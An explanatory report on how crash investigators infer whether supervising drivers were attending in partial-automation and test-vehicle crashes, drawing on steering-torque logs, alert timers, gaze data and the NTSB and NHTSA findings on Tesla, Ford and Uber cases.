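# Establishing driver engagement from evidence in partial-automation and test-vehicle crashes

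## What it means to show that a supervising driver was attending

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E that was steering itself along Interstate 95 in Philadelphia ran into a stopped car at 72 mph, and two people died. The Ford's driver monitoring system, which uses a camera and software to estimate whether a driver is attending, had classified the driver as attentive with high confidence throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that she had disengaged from the driving task.

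After a crash involving partial automation or a test vehicle, investigators have to work out whether the person meant to supervise the car was doing so. No instrument records attention, so they have to rely on forces on the steering wheel, warnings the car gave, camera data, phone records, and the fact that nobody braked. Each of these bears on a narrower question than whether the driver was attending.

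### Partial automation and the people who supervise it

A partial-automation system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes such systems as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Under SAE's standard, Level 2 systems have only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events, so some failures are expected, and the driver's job is to catch them.

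Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise, which maintains speed and following distance, does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this limit because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. According to the NTSB, the owner's manual does not specifically mention the limit. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. On Interstate 95 at three in the morning, only the driver could reasonably be relied on to avoid a stationary car.

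Driver engagement means watching the road, understanding the situation and being ready to act. It requires more than having hands on the wheel or eyes forward. It is also hard to sustain. The NTSB cites decades of research from several industries showing that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and tend to grow complacent about it.

In a production car, the supervisor is whoever is driving, and nobody has trained them for the role. The NTSB never established how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with the car, whose registered owner shared her surname. Ford's instructions to such a driver are in the owner's manual, and on the road only the car's own monitoring enforces them.

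A test operator, by contrast, is employed to supervise a developmental self-driving vehicle and intervene when it fails. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian while a test operator sat in the driver's seat. Developmental systems are expected to fail, as the NTSB pointed out in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), so the risk depends heavily on the safeguards around them. Uber had weakened those safeguards by deactivating the Volvo's factory collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Its own system would not brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one per vehicle five months before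 the crash, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), which cited Bloomberg.

Employing the supervising driver changes the available evidence as well as the driver's duty. Uber's vehicle had a camera facing the operator, so investigators could watch what she did. A second crew member, had there been one, would also have been a witness. When the operator is paid, the inquiry extends to the employer, and the NTSB named Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as one of the contributing causes.

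### Five separate questions

"Was the driver paying attention?" combines five questions: whether the automation was on, whether someone was in the driving position, whether their hands were on the wheel, where their eyes were, and whether their mind was on the road. A firm answer to one settles little about the others. For example, a driver in hands-free mode can watch the road with both hands in her lap, and a driver can grip the wheel while thinking about something else.

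Much of the evidence comes from the car. The event data recorder, usually part of the airbag control module, stores speed, pedal and similar data from just before an impact. In both Ford crashes that the NTSB examined, one in San Antonio, Texas, and the other eight days later in Philadelphia, the recorder kept five seconds of data. US rules do not require cars to have a recorder, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, estimates that 99.5% of model-year 2021 passenger vehicles have one.

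Manufacturer logs are any further data the manufacturer chooses to store in the car's other computers, and reading them can require the manufacturer's help. Telematics is data the car sends wirelessly to the manufacturer, and it can cover all of a trip or none of it. One of Ford's telematics programs recorded none of the Philadelphia drive, and another took its last sample 23 seconds before impact.

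The federal rule on event data recorders does not require them to store whether the automation was on, so investigators usually have to find this out from manufacturer logs or telematics. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's support, neither its own investigators nor local police could have determined whether the two cars were in BlueCruise. Even with Ford's help, some data were missing. In San Antonio, the module that runs BlueCruise saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Investigators could still use data from the driver monitoring module, which stores data only while BlueCruise is engaged. Drivers' own accounts are less helpful. The Philadelphia driver correctly told police that the car was in "auto drive" but wrongly said that she was doing no more than 64 mph.

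Seat-belt data, marks on the belt and airbag, witnesses and cabin images can all help show whether someone was in the driving position. After a Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, people at the scene found the driver buckled into his seat, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. Belt data alone can mislead. In the Philadelphia crash, the recorder in the stopped Hyundai that the Ford hit showed the driver's belt latched, but he was climbing out of the car at the time. Photographs taken afterwards suggested that the belt had been buckled with nobody under it.

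**Were hands on the wheel?** Many cars check this by measuring steering torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the wheel, and give a hands-on alert when they have detected none for a set time. Because a light grip may not register, a careful report states only what the system detected, as the NTSB did when it wrote in a note on Mountain View that Autopilot "did not detect the driver's hands on the steering wheel". The question is mostly irrelevant in hands-free BlueCruise, which requires torque only to start the mode.

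Cabin video can show where the driver was looking, and so can a driver monitoring system, which assigns the driver's gaze to zones such as the windshield or the instruments. Alerts for looking away give a less precise record but cover more of the trip. Gaze direction alone does not establish what the driver was looking at. In the Philadelphia crash, the gaze data placed the driver's eyes on the windshield, but a single photograph from the same camera showed something resembling a phone in her hand.

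Investigators can only infer whether the driver's mind was on the road. The NTSB distinguishes intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos, from unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering. Misuse tends to leave traces on a device, but mind-wandering leaves almost none, and the driver may not be aware of it or willing to admit it. The San Antonio driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

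Investigators therefore infer that a driver was not attending if a hazard was in view long enough for an attentive person to act and the driver did nothing. The inference is reasonable, but a lack of response can have other explanations. The NTSB itself cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who see the hazard coming and expect the car to deal with it. Those drivers are watching the hazard but are not ready to act, so they do not meet the definition of engagement even though they are not distracted in any ordinary sense.

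Alcohol also makes a driver's failure to react harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, against a legal limit of 0.08, and a driver that impaired might fail to react with or without a phone. The agency attributed her lack of response to impairment, disengagement and speeding as "potentially interacting factors", and did not try to determine how much each contributed.

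Showing overreliance requires a further inference. The NTSB uses the word for operating an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed, and often pairs it with "complacency". Saying that a driver was looking at a screen because she trusted the car explains her behavior as well as describing it, and the evidence for the explanation is usually weaker.

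### Who gathers the evidence, and what for

Police arrive first, to investigate whether somebody committed a crime, and the evidence they collect in the first hours affects what anyone can learn later. In San Antonio, officers interviewed the Ford driver on body camera, checked him for intoxication and took the data from the event data recorder. Texas does not automatically require toxicology tests after a fatal crash, so the finding that he was sober rests on that roadside check. In Philadelphia, police obtained a blood sample by warrant after the driver refused to give one. The available reports did not give a collection time, so the NTSB could conclude little from the result and relied on a hospital test instead. Police can also seek evidence from a suspect's phone and online accounts. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, citing the Arizona Republic,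 reports that Tempe police determined that Uber's operator had been watching a television show.

The NTSB investigates why a crash happened and how to prevent the next one. It issues a statement of probable cause, which does not assign legal liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. It can only recommend changes. These limits let it reach conclusions that would be risky in a courtroom. Its probable cause for the Philadelphia crash includes distraction "likely from cell phone use", though its investigators never obtained the phone and the state police could not download the data. A prosecutor would need much more evidence to base a charge on phone use.

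NHTSA can regulate vehicles and seek recalls, so it looks for defects. It treats one driver's lapse mainly as evidence about the product, including whether the design lets people stop watching. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the event, but a manufacturer can't report a crash until it learns of it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when a state police officer asked the NTSB about BlueCruise and the NTSB called Ford.

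The NTSB learned of a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, from the defect investigation that NHTSA opened in June 2016 in response, according to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Both agencies then examined the car, NHTSA to look for possible defects in Tesla's emergency braking and Autopilot, and the NTSB to learn how the driver had used Autopilot.

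### The seven main crashes

Four of the crashes that come up repeatedly in this field involved Tesla's Autopilot. Two were the Williston and Mountain View crashes. In the others, a driver in Culver City, California, ran into the back of a fire truck, as E&E News' *Feds* reported, and a car in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a tractor-trailer. Those Teslas measured driver engagement by steering torque. The two Fords also had a camera on the driver's face, so only the later production-car crashes have a gaze record. The Tempe operator was on video throughout.

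| Date | Place | Vehicle | Supervision | Evidence bearing on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2016 | Williston, Florida | Tesla Model S | Driver, Autopilot | Steering-torque log, hands-on alerts, portable devices, absence of any reaction |
| January 22, 2018 | Culver City, California | Tesla Model S | Driver, Autopilot | Steering-torque log, absence of any reaction |
| March 18, 2018 | Tempe, Arizona | Modified Volvo XC90 (Uber prototype) | Test operator | Cabin video, streaming evidence, the vehicle's record of late steering |
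| March 23, 2018 | Mountain View, California | Tesla Model X | Driver, Autopilot | Steering-torque log, evidence of phone game use, absence of any reaction |
| March 1, 2019 | Delray Beach, Florida | Tesla car | Driver, Autopilot | Steering-torque log, absence of any reaction |
| February 24, 2024 | San Antonio, Texas | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Driver, hands-free BlueCruise | Gaze data, one cabin photograph, alerts, records for one of two phones, driver's statements, absence of any reaction |
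| March 3, 2024 | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Driver, hands-free BlueCruise | Gaze data, one cabin photograph, one alert, call records, absence of any reaction |

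## How steering torque and hands-on alerts are recorded

For the four Tesla crashes, the fullest record of what the driver was doing is a log of forces on the steering wheel. Several steps connect a hand on the wheel to an entry in that log, and a figure such as "25 seconds in 37 minutes" depends on all of them. Tesla changed some of these steps between crashes.

### From the steering wheel to a reading

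Power steering needs a torque sensor whether or not the car can steer itself, because the assisting motor has to push in proportion to the driver's effort. The usual design relies on a torsion bar, a thin steel rod that joins the upper part of the steering column to the lower part. When a driver turns the wheel, the front tires resist, and the bar twists slightly before the lower part follows. A sensor measures the difference in angle between the two ends of the bar. Because the bar behaves like a spring, the torque follows from the twist:

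T = k × θ

Here T is the torque, θ is the angle of twist and k is the stiffness of the bar.

To use made-up numbers, suppose a driver rests one hand on the right side of the rim, 0.2 meters from the center, with a force of 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-liter bottle of water. The torque is 5 × 0.2 = 1 newton-meter, which would twist a torsion bar with a stiffness of 2 newton-meters per degree by half a degree. Software with a threshold of 0.5 newton-meters would detect a hand. A 2-newton touch at the same point would produce only 0.4 newton-meters, and the software would not detect it.

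The same sensor can distinguish the driver's force from the car's own steering. When the motor steers and nobody is holding the wheel, the wheel turns with the column and the torsion bar barely twists. A hand on the rim drags on the wheel or pulls it to one side, which twists the bar more.

In its Williston report, the NTSB noted that the weight of the hands on the wheel was enough to register. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019) on Culver City, Autosteer (the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane) switches off when the torque exceeds a second, higher threshold. A driver who wants to keep Autopilot on therefore has to apply enough torque to register but not enough to switch Autosteer off. Whether a lack of measurable torque means the driver's hands are off the wheel is a separate question.

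### Timers and alerts

When the software stops detecting torque, it starts a timer. If the timer reaches its limit, a visual alert appears on the instrument panel. The NTSB's final brief on Culver City, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, gives the next steps for that car: a chime after 15 more seconds without torque, a second chime 10 seconds later, and a third after another 5 seconds, when the car also began slowing to a stop. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) gives the same intervals for the Williston car. In both cars, slowing therefore began 30 seconds after the visual alert if the driver ignored every warning.

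Detectable torque at any point cancelled the warnings and reset the timer. On the Williston car, a driver could repeat this cycle any number of times.

The time allowed before the first alert varied a great deal. Besides speed and the presence of a vehicle ahead, the Culver City car took account of the type of road, sideways acceleration in curves and the driver's use of the pedals. A system error could bring up the alert at once. The NTSB's reports give these intervals for a car on a fairly straight road:

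| Car and software | Speed | Time without torque before the first visual alert |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, version 7.1 (Williston) | Above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes, longer behind another vehicle |
| Tesla, version 7.1 (Williston) | 45 mph and below | No alert |
| Tesla, version 8 (September 2016), on roads it classed as "preferred" | Above 45 mph | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle |
| Tesla, version 8, on the same roads | 8 to 45 mph | 10 minutes |
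| Tesla, version of December 2017 (Culver City) | Above 45 mph | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle |
| Tesla, version of December 2017 (Culver City) | 8 to 25 mph | 10 minutes |
| Tesla, version in use in August 2019 | Below 25 mph | 2 minutes |
| Ford, hands-required BlueCruise (2022 Mach-E) | No speed condition given | 15 seconds |

After the Williston crash, Tesla released version 8, which shortened the timer and added a lockout. According to the NTSB, a driver who had received alerts on three separate occasions would lose Autosteer for an hour or until he restarted the car. The Culver City car, on later software, gave four visual alerts in under 14 minutes but kept steering. Either Tesla had changed the rule by then or alerts that the driver answered early did not count. Tesla revised the timing again after the Mountain View crash, and GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* describes the update's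 hands-off alerts as "more immediate".

Ford's figure is much lower. According to the NTSB's 2026 report, BlueCruise's hands-required mode gives its first warning after 15 seconds without steering input. That mode also tracks the driver's gaze, so torque is only one of two checks. The timer did not apply in the two Ford crashes, which happened in hands-free mode.

### How the log is stored

The car records each of these stages. *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (Electronic Design, 2017) describes the Williston data in detail. One variable held the hands-on state, which had one of these values: hands required and detected, hands required and not detected, visual warning, first chime, or hands not required. The value was "hands not required" when the car slowed almost to a stop and Autopilot disengaged. The car recorded some variables once a second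 and others only when they changed, with GPS timestamps.

The car wrote this data to a removable memory card, which normally keeps it for the life of the vehicle, and periodically uploaded copies to Tesla. Data newer than the last upload existed only in the car. The card from the Williston crash held about 510 megabytes in 87 files, most of them in a format that only Tesla's software could convert. Of the hundreds of variables the car could record, Tesla converted the 53 that the NTSB had judged relevant, along with 42 kinds of error message.

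Investigators therefore worked from data that the manufacturer had converted. A Tesla representative had removed the card from the Williston car before NHTSA's crash investigators learned of the crash, and the investigators received a converted copy. After the Culver City crash, Tesla downloaded the data wirelessly and gave it to the NTSB on request.

### Williston

The Williston trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. According to the NTSB, the car detected steering torque for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, or about 1%. It showed the visual alert seven times and went on to the first chime six times, but never reached the second.

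Electronic Design reports that the car detected hands for only one to three seconds after each of the six chimes. According to NHTSA's report, the driver took an average of 16 seconds to respond to the visual alert, and the chime sounded 15 seconds after that alert. In the second of the trip's three stretches of Autopilot, the chime sounded for all three alerts and his average response time was 16.7 seconds, so his hand returned to the wheel less than two seconds after the chime on average. He was evidently responding to the chime, and either did not see the message on the panel or chose to wait. A driver looking through the windshield might miss a message on the panel, so the delay alone does not show that he was looking away from the road.

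The last trip was not unusual for him. Over three drives that day, he used Autopilot for nearly three and a half hours, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 2 minutes 49 seconds. NHTSA counted 36 visual alerts, 21 first chimes and no second chimes.

He switched Autopilot on for the last time 6 minutes 11 seconds before the crash. In that stretch the car detected his hands once, for three seconds, and gave no alerts. NHTSA does not say when it detected them. In each of the three stretches, the number of detections was exactly one more than the number of visual alerts: five and four, four and three, one and none. That would fit a hand on the wheel each time he switched Autopilot on, followed by one touch after each alert. If so, the car did not detect his hands for about the last six minutes before the crash. That final gap lasted at least 1 minute 51 seconds, because the NTSB found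 no driver input of any kind after he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph that long before the crash.

Six minutes passed without a warning, although the timer allowed five at most. For roughly the first minute, the car was traveling at about 45 mph, a speed at which the software gave no alerts on a straight road. The driver then raised the cruising speed several times, which may have reset the timer, because NHTSA lists the speed-setting stalk among the controls the car used to measure driver engagement. A reset seems more likely than a full five-minute count, since the longer intervals applied behind another vehicle and the Tesla had one ahead for only about 30 seconds. In either case, the lack of an alert is not evidence that his hands were on the wheel.

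### Culver City

On the Culver City driver's commute, Autopilot was on for 29 minutes and detected steering torque for 78 seconds, or 4.5% of that time. The NTSB reports that in the last stretch, the 13 minutes 48 seconds before the crash, the car detected torque for 51 seconds and showed the visual alert four times. A chime followed only the first alert.

According to the earlier NTSB factual report, the driver put his hands on the wheel immediately after each alert. That cannot be quite right for the first alert, because a chime sounded after another 15 seconds without torque. No chime followed the other three alerts, so he must have responded to each within 15 seconds.

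The last alert came about nine minutes into the stretch, and the last detected torque ended about a minute later. For the remaining 3 minutes 41 seconds, the car detected no steering torque and gave no warning. It was following other vehicles in heavy traffic and had slowed to below 25 mph, where the timer allowed ten minutes without detected torque before an alert.

Tesla had cut that limit to two minutes by the time the NTSB published its brief. If the shorter limit had applied and the car had stayed below 25 mph throughout the gap, an alert would have appeared about 1 minute 41 seconds before impact. The alert might have prompted the driver to put a hand back on the wheel, but it would not necessarily have helped the driver see the fire truck, which came into view only three or four seconds before the crash, when the vehicle ahead changed lanes.

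### Mountain View and Delray Beach

Wagman (2020), in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, reported from the NTSB's files that Autopilot was on continuously for the last 18 minutes 55 seconds before the Mountain View crash and detected no torque for 34.4% of that time. It therefore detected torque for almost two-thirds of the period, a far larger share than at Williston or Culver City. The car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert.

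The time without torque was 34.4% of 1,135 seconds, or about six and a half minutes (390 seconds). The three alerts in that time represent only two gaps that outlasted the timer, because a chime only follows a visual alert that the driver has not answered.

ISHN's *Driver mystery behind Tesla crash* (2018) reports, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that all three alerts came more than 15 minutes before the crash, which places them in the first 3 minutes 55 seconds of the stretch. Even if the car detected no torque during that time, at least 2 minutes 35 seconds of the six and a half minutes without torque must have fallen in the last 15 minutes. The car gave no alert in those 15 minutes, so each gap in torque must have been too short to trigger one.

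The last minute contains some of these short gaps. The car detected the driver's hands three times, for a total of 34 seconds, which leaves 26 seconds without torque. About six of those seconds came at the end. The other 20 were spread over at most three gaps, all much shorter than two minutes.

The early alerts also suggest that the Mountain View car had a shorter timer than the Culver City car, because two gaps of two minutes would not fit into 3 minutes 55 seconds. The Mountain View car was a 2017 model, and the NTSB noted in its Culver City brief that newer Teslas had different hardware and alert timings. A system error or some other trigger could also have caused an early alert, so the timer's length remains uncertain.

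A timer that resets at every touch does not limit the total time without torque. If a driver touched the wheel for one second after every 119 seconds, a two-minute timer would never trigger an alert, although the log would record torque for only 0.8% of the drive, less than at Williston. Avoiding alerts with Ford's 15-second timer would take a one-second touch every 15 seconds, raising the share to nearly 7%. A record without alerts is therefore more informative when the timer is short, but it is evidence only about whether the driver touched the wheel.

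CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) gives the NTSB's account of the last seconds before the crash, based on the car's data. About 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before impact, Autosteer began steering left, toward the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. The car detected no steering torque from the driver from then until it hit the barrier.

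For comparison, Wagman reports that on an earlier trip in the same log, on February 27, Autosteer turned the wheel toward the same wedge while the car was detecting the driver's hands. The log shows a small correction in the other direction two seconds later.

In the Delray Beach crash, the driver switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before his car hit the truck, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for just under 8 seconds before impact, according to Truckinginfo. Tesla said in a statement carried by Good Morning America that he had not used Autopilot at any other time on that drive. None of the timers in the table above could have run out in 10 seconds, so the alert record is not evidence of how he was behaving.

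| Crash | Share of Autopilot time with torque detected | Alerts | Final gap before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | About 1% (25 seconds of 37 minutes, whole trip) | 7 visual, 6 audible | At least 1 min 51 s, probably about 6 min |
| Culver City | About 6% (51 seconds of the last 13 min 48 s) | 4 visual, 1 audible | 3 min 41 s |
| Mountain View | 65.6% of the last 18 min 55 s | 2 visual, 1 audible | About 6 s |
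| Delray Beach | About 20% (roughly 2 of 10 seconds) | Too little time for a timed alert | Just under 8 s |

The percentages are a poor basis for comparing the drivers because the Delray Beach figure covers ten seconds and the Williston figure covers a whole trip. The final gaps are easier to compare. At Williston and Culver City, the drivers had probably gone for minutes without applying measurable torque, and the NTSB took the 3 minutes 41 seconds at Culver City as a sign of overreliance. At Mountain View and Delray Beach, the final gap lasted only seconds. Attentive drivers routinely leave gaps that long, so the evidence for inattention in those two crashes has to come mostly from other sources.

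### What an alert proves, and what a response proves

A timed alert proves that the car had detected no torque for at least the set time. With a 2-minute timer, a visual alert means at least 2 minutes without detected torque, and a chime means at least 2 minutes 15 seconds. An investigator needs to know the car's software version and speed to work out this minimum. The same visual alert could mean one minute without torque on the Williston car and ten minutes on the Culver City car in slow traffic.

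Some alerts are triggered by a change of mode rather than by the timer. In San Antonio, the Ford's partial telematics data from earlier in the trip show two alerts telling the driver to keep his hands on the wheel. The NTSB found that both came as BlueCruise switched from hands-free to hands-required mode. The driver had been allowed to take his hands off the wheel until then, so these alerts are not evidence that he had been neglecting anything.

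An alert also doesn't show what the driver did after answering it. ISHN's article on the Mountain View crash opens by saying the driver failed to heed alerts "in the minutes before a fatal crash", but it also puts those alerts more than 15 minutes before the crash and reports that the car detected his hands three times in the last minute. The alerts are evidence of two long gaps in hands-on detection early in the drive, not that he was ignoring a warning when the car steered left.

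A prompt response proves that the driver was conscious, could reach the wheel, and either noticed the alert or happened to move. It makes sleep or a medical emergency unlikely at that moment. It does not prove that he was looking at the road, since a driver can find the wheel by touch. The Williston driver repeatedly responded to the chime by touching the wheel for a few seconds, which was all the system required. The San Antonio driver responded to both of his alerts within two seconds, but the surviving data end about five and a half minutes before he hit the stationary Honda.

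## What a torque log cannot show about attention

A torque log may show no hands on the wheel when the driver is holding it and watching the road, or a long run of hands-on readings when the driver is reading a text message. An investigator cannot identify either case from the log alone and has to judge from other evidence how likely each one is.

### Hands that the car misses

The torque from a hand resting on the wheel depends on the hand's position as well as its weight. A hand on the right side of the rim pulls the wheel clockwise, but the same hand at the bottom hangs directly below the center and has almost no turning effect. Two hands resting evenly on opposite sides produce opposite torques, which cancel.

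The Culver City driver told the NTSB that with Autopilot on he would lightly touch the bottom of the wheel, and that on the morning of the crash he had kept touch on it while resting his hand on his knee. The car detected torque for 78 seconds in 29 minutes. This record cannot confirm or refute his account, because a light touch at the bottom of the rim might well go undetected for minutes, and a hand in his lap would have left the same record. He was wrong about at least one thing the car did record, saying he had set the cruising speed to 65 mph when it was set to 80.

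He also said that Autopilot sometimes switched off when he was holding the wheel. NHTSA's testers found something similar. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency's summary of its Autopilot defect investigation, reports that the system resisted drivers who tried to steer and that Autosteer switched off if they persisted. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA worried that Tesla's design discouraged people from taking part in driving. The design also affects the evidence, because it gives drivers a reason to hold the wheel lightly, which is the kind of hold the sensor misses.

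Tesla's alerts came to describe more accurately what the sensor measures. The driver in the Culver City crash received an alert to place his hands on the wheel. Drivers of the 2020 Model 3s that Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed for *Finding windows of opportunity* received one to apply a "slight turning force". Only the later wording would make sense to a driver whose hands were already on the wheel.

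### Torque from drivers who are not attending

The opposite error, treating torque as proof of attention, is at least as serious. The sensor measures force on the steering wheel whether it comes from an attentive driver's hand, an inattentive driver's hand, or something other than a hand. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB concluded from the single cabin photograph that the Ford driver's forearms were resting on the steering wheel while she held what was probably a phone. Her car was in hands-free mode and was not checking for torque. If it had been, her forearms might have satisfied the check.

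Some inattentive drivers apply a lot of torque. NHTSA analyzed 446 Tesla crashes in detail, and in 55 of them the driver seems to have turned Autosteer off accidentally by pushing or nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds after Autosteer went off. The agency thought the main cause was disengaged drivers together with the design of Autopilot. An investigator who took torque as a sign of engagement would misread these logs, because the strong reading just before the crash came from a driver who apparently did not know the car had stopped steering.

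NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), from an earlier stage of the same investigation, covers sixteen crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with detailed data, the car logged the driver's hands as on the wheel leading up to the impact, and the driver took no evasive action between two and five seconds before it.

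Nine of the eleven cars gave no alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during the final stretch of Autopilot use. NHTSA concluded that drivers may have been complying with Tesla's system as designed.

NHTSA does not say how long a period "leading up to" covers. In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second, but a driver who looked up, saw a fire truck and grabbed the wheel would produce the same reading. In most of the sixteen emergency-scene crashes, a collision warning sounded immediately before impact, which gave drivers a reason to grab the wheel.

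The alert counts are harder to dismiss. A car that had gone for minutes without detecting torque should have given an alert, so the drivers without alerts must have been touching the wheel fairly often or have switched Autopilot on only recently. But the document's counts are not quite consistent. The first seems to imply that five cars gave an alert in the last minute, while another has only two drivers receiving one in the last five minutes.

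The Culver City crash is on NHTSA's list of sixteen, and the NTSB's log for that car shows no detected torque in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. Either Culver City was not among the eleven, which NHTSA does not identify, or the two agencies meant different things by "hands on the wheel."

Because the sample contains only crashes, it cannot show how often drivers with their hands on the wheel steer safely around a fire truck, or that holding the wheel makes no difference. It does show that a hands-on reading does not prove attention. NHTSA's 2024 summary reached the same conclusion from a much larger set of crashes, in which drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement.

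### "Not detected" and "off the wheel" at Mountain View

Public argument about the Mountain View crash focused on six seconds without a torque reading, and the wording changed as the story spread. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) reproduces Tesla's statement of March 30, 2018, a week after the crash, that "the driver's hands were not detected on the wheel for six seconds" before the collision. The statement described the log fairly, but the car had measured torque, so the word "hands" was already an interpretation.

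The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported Tesla as saying that the logs showed the driver "didn't have his hands on the steering wheel", a stronger claim than that his hands were not detected. The Independent put the stronger claim in its headline, *Tesla’s autopilot was on and driver’s hands were off wheel*, when the NTSB issued its preliminary findings in June. CNN's *NTSB* (2018) mixed the two versions in one sentence, saying that his hands "were on the wheel" for about 34 of the last 60 seconds and "were not detected" in the last six. The preliminary report used "detected" for the earlier contacts as well, in the passage reprinted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018).

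In its final account in 2020, the NTSB named what the car had measured. "No driver-applied steering wheel torque was detected" when Autosteer turned the wheel toward the barrier, according to the text carried by CollisionWeek. In the same sentence, the agency called this a "hands-off steering indication", so it was still using its old vocabulary.

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, wrote in 4brad's *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out* that Tesla's system cannot detect that hands are off the wheel, and that drivers commonly have their hands on it without producing any torque. He is right about the sensor, so an investigator who writes "hands off" based on the torque log is assuming something the log does not establish.

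The driver's hands may nevertheless have been off the wheel at Mountain View. A resting hand tends to drag on a moving wheel, so the absence of torque while Autosteer was steering left is better evidence of this than six seconds without torque on a straight road would be. It is still not proof, because a light touch could follow a small movement of the wheel without resisting it much.

On April 10, Tesla went further and claimed that only inattention could explain the crash. In the statement that Fortune quotes, the company argued that the day was clear, that the driver could see several hundred feet ahead, and that, according to his family, he knew Autopilot was unreliable at that spot. It also said the car had given him "multiple warnings" to watch the road.

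There is a reasonable case that the driver was not looking at the road. He had received reminders that morning, so he almost certainly knew he was supposed to keep his hands on the wheel. On earlier trips he had corrected the steering when Autopilot headed for the same area, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). A driver who had dealt with this fault before would surely have acted if he had been looking as the car approached the barrier.

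But the warnings add almost nothing to that case, because they came more than 15 minutes before the crash and the car detected his hands several times afterward. The alerts were prompts to put his hands on the wheel, though in its April statement Tesla described them as warnings to watch the road. The car gave no warning when it steered toward the barrier. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, said in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* that the car "was silent" as it drove into the median. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told reporters she found Tesla's statement "shocking", according to Carrier Management (2018).

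The argument from visibility is much better and does not depend on the alerts or the torque log. The NTSB eventually agreed that the driver was distracted, based on evidence that he was playing a game on his phone. It also found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed to the crash. So Tesla seems to have been right that he was not paying attention, but wrong that this fully explained the crash. By then the NTSB had removed Tesla from the investigation for releasing information that the agency had not yet checked.

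### What drivers do with their hands and eyes

If hands on the wheel reliably coincided with eyes on the road, a torque log would be a decent guide to attention despite its errors. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) looked for such a link among sixteen Tesla owners who used Autopilot every day, recording video and audio in each owner's car for three days.

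A study of Autopilot owners found no relation between whether drivers had their eyes on the road and whether they had their hands on the wheel. With Autopilot on, some owners mostly kept their hands on the wheel, while others mostly kept them off and supervised. For the second group, a log with very little torque would be normal whether or not the driver was paying attention.

A later study seems at first to disagree. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, also followed sixteen Tesla owners, on free-flowing highways. They coded where the drivers looked and how they held the wheel around the times Autopilot went on and off, and during steady use in between. As soon as Autopilot was on, the share of hands-free driving rose by 32% and glances downward and to the center screen increased "above 18%". Both increases lasted over the same period,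 until the driver was about to take over again.

The two results are compatible. Switching Autopilot on changes both behaviors, so a comparison of manual driving with Autopilot driving would show increases in both hands-off time and eyes-off time. But when the car was already on Autopilot, a crash investigator needs to know whether missing torque during that period indicates that the driver was looking away from the road. Shutko and colleagues addressed that question more directly and found that it did not for their drivers. Sixteen enthusiasts observed for three days are a weak basis for a general rule, and both studies concern older versions of Autopilot.

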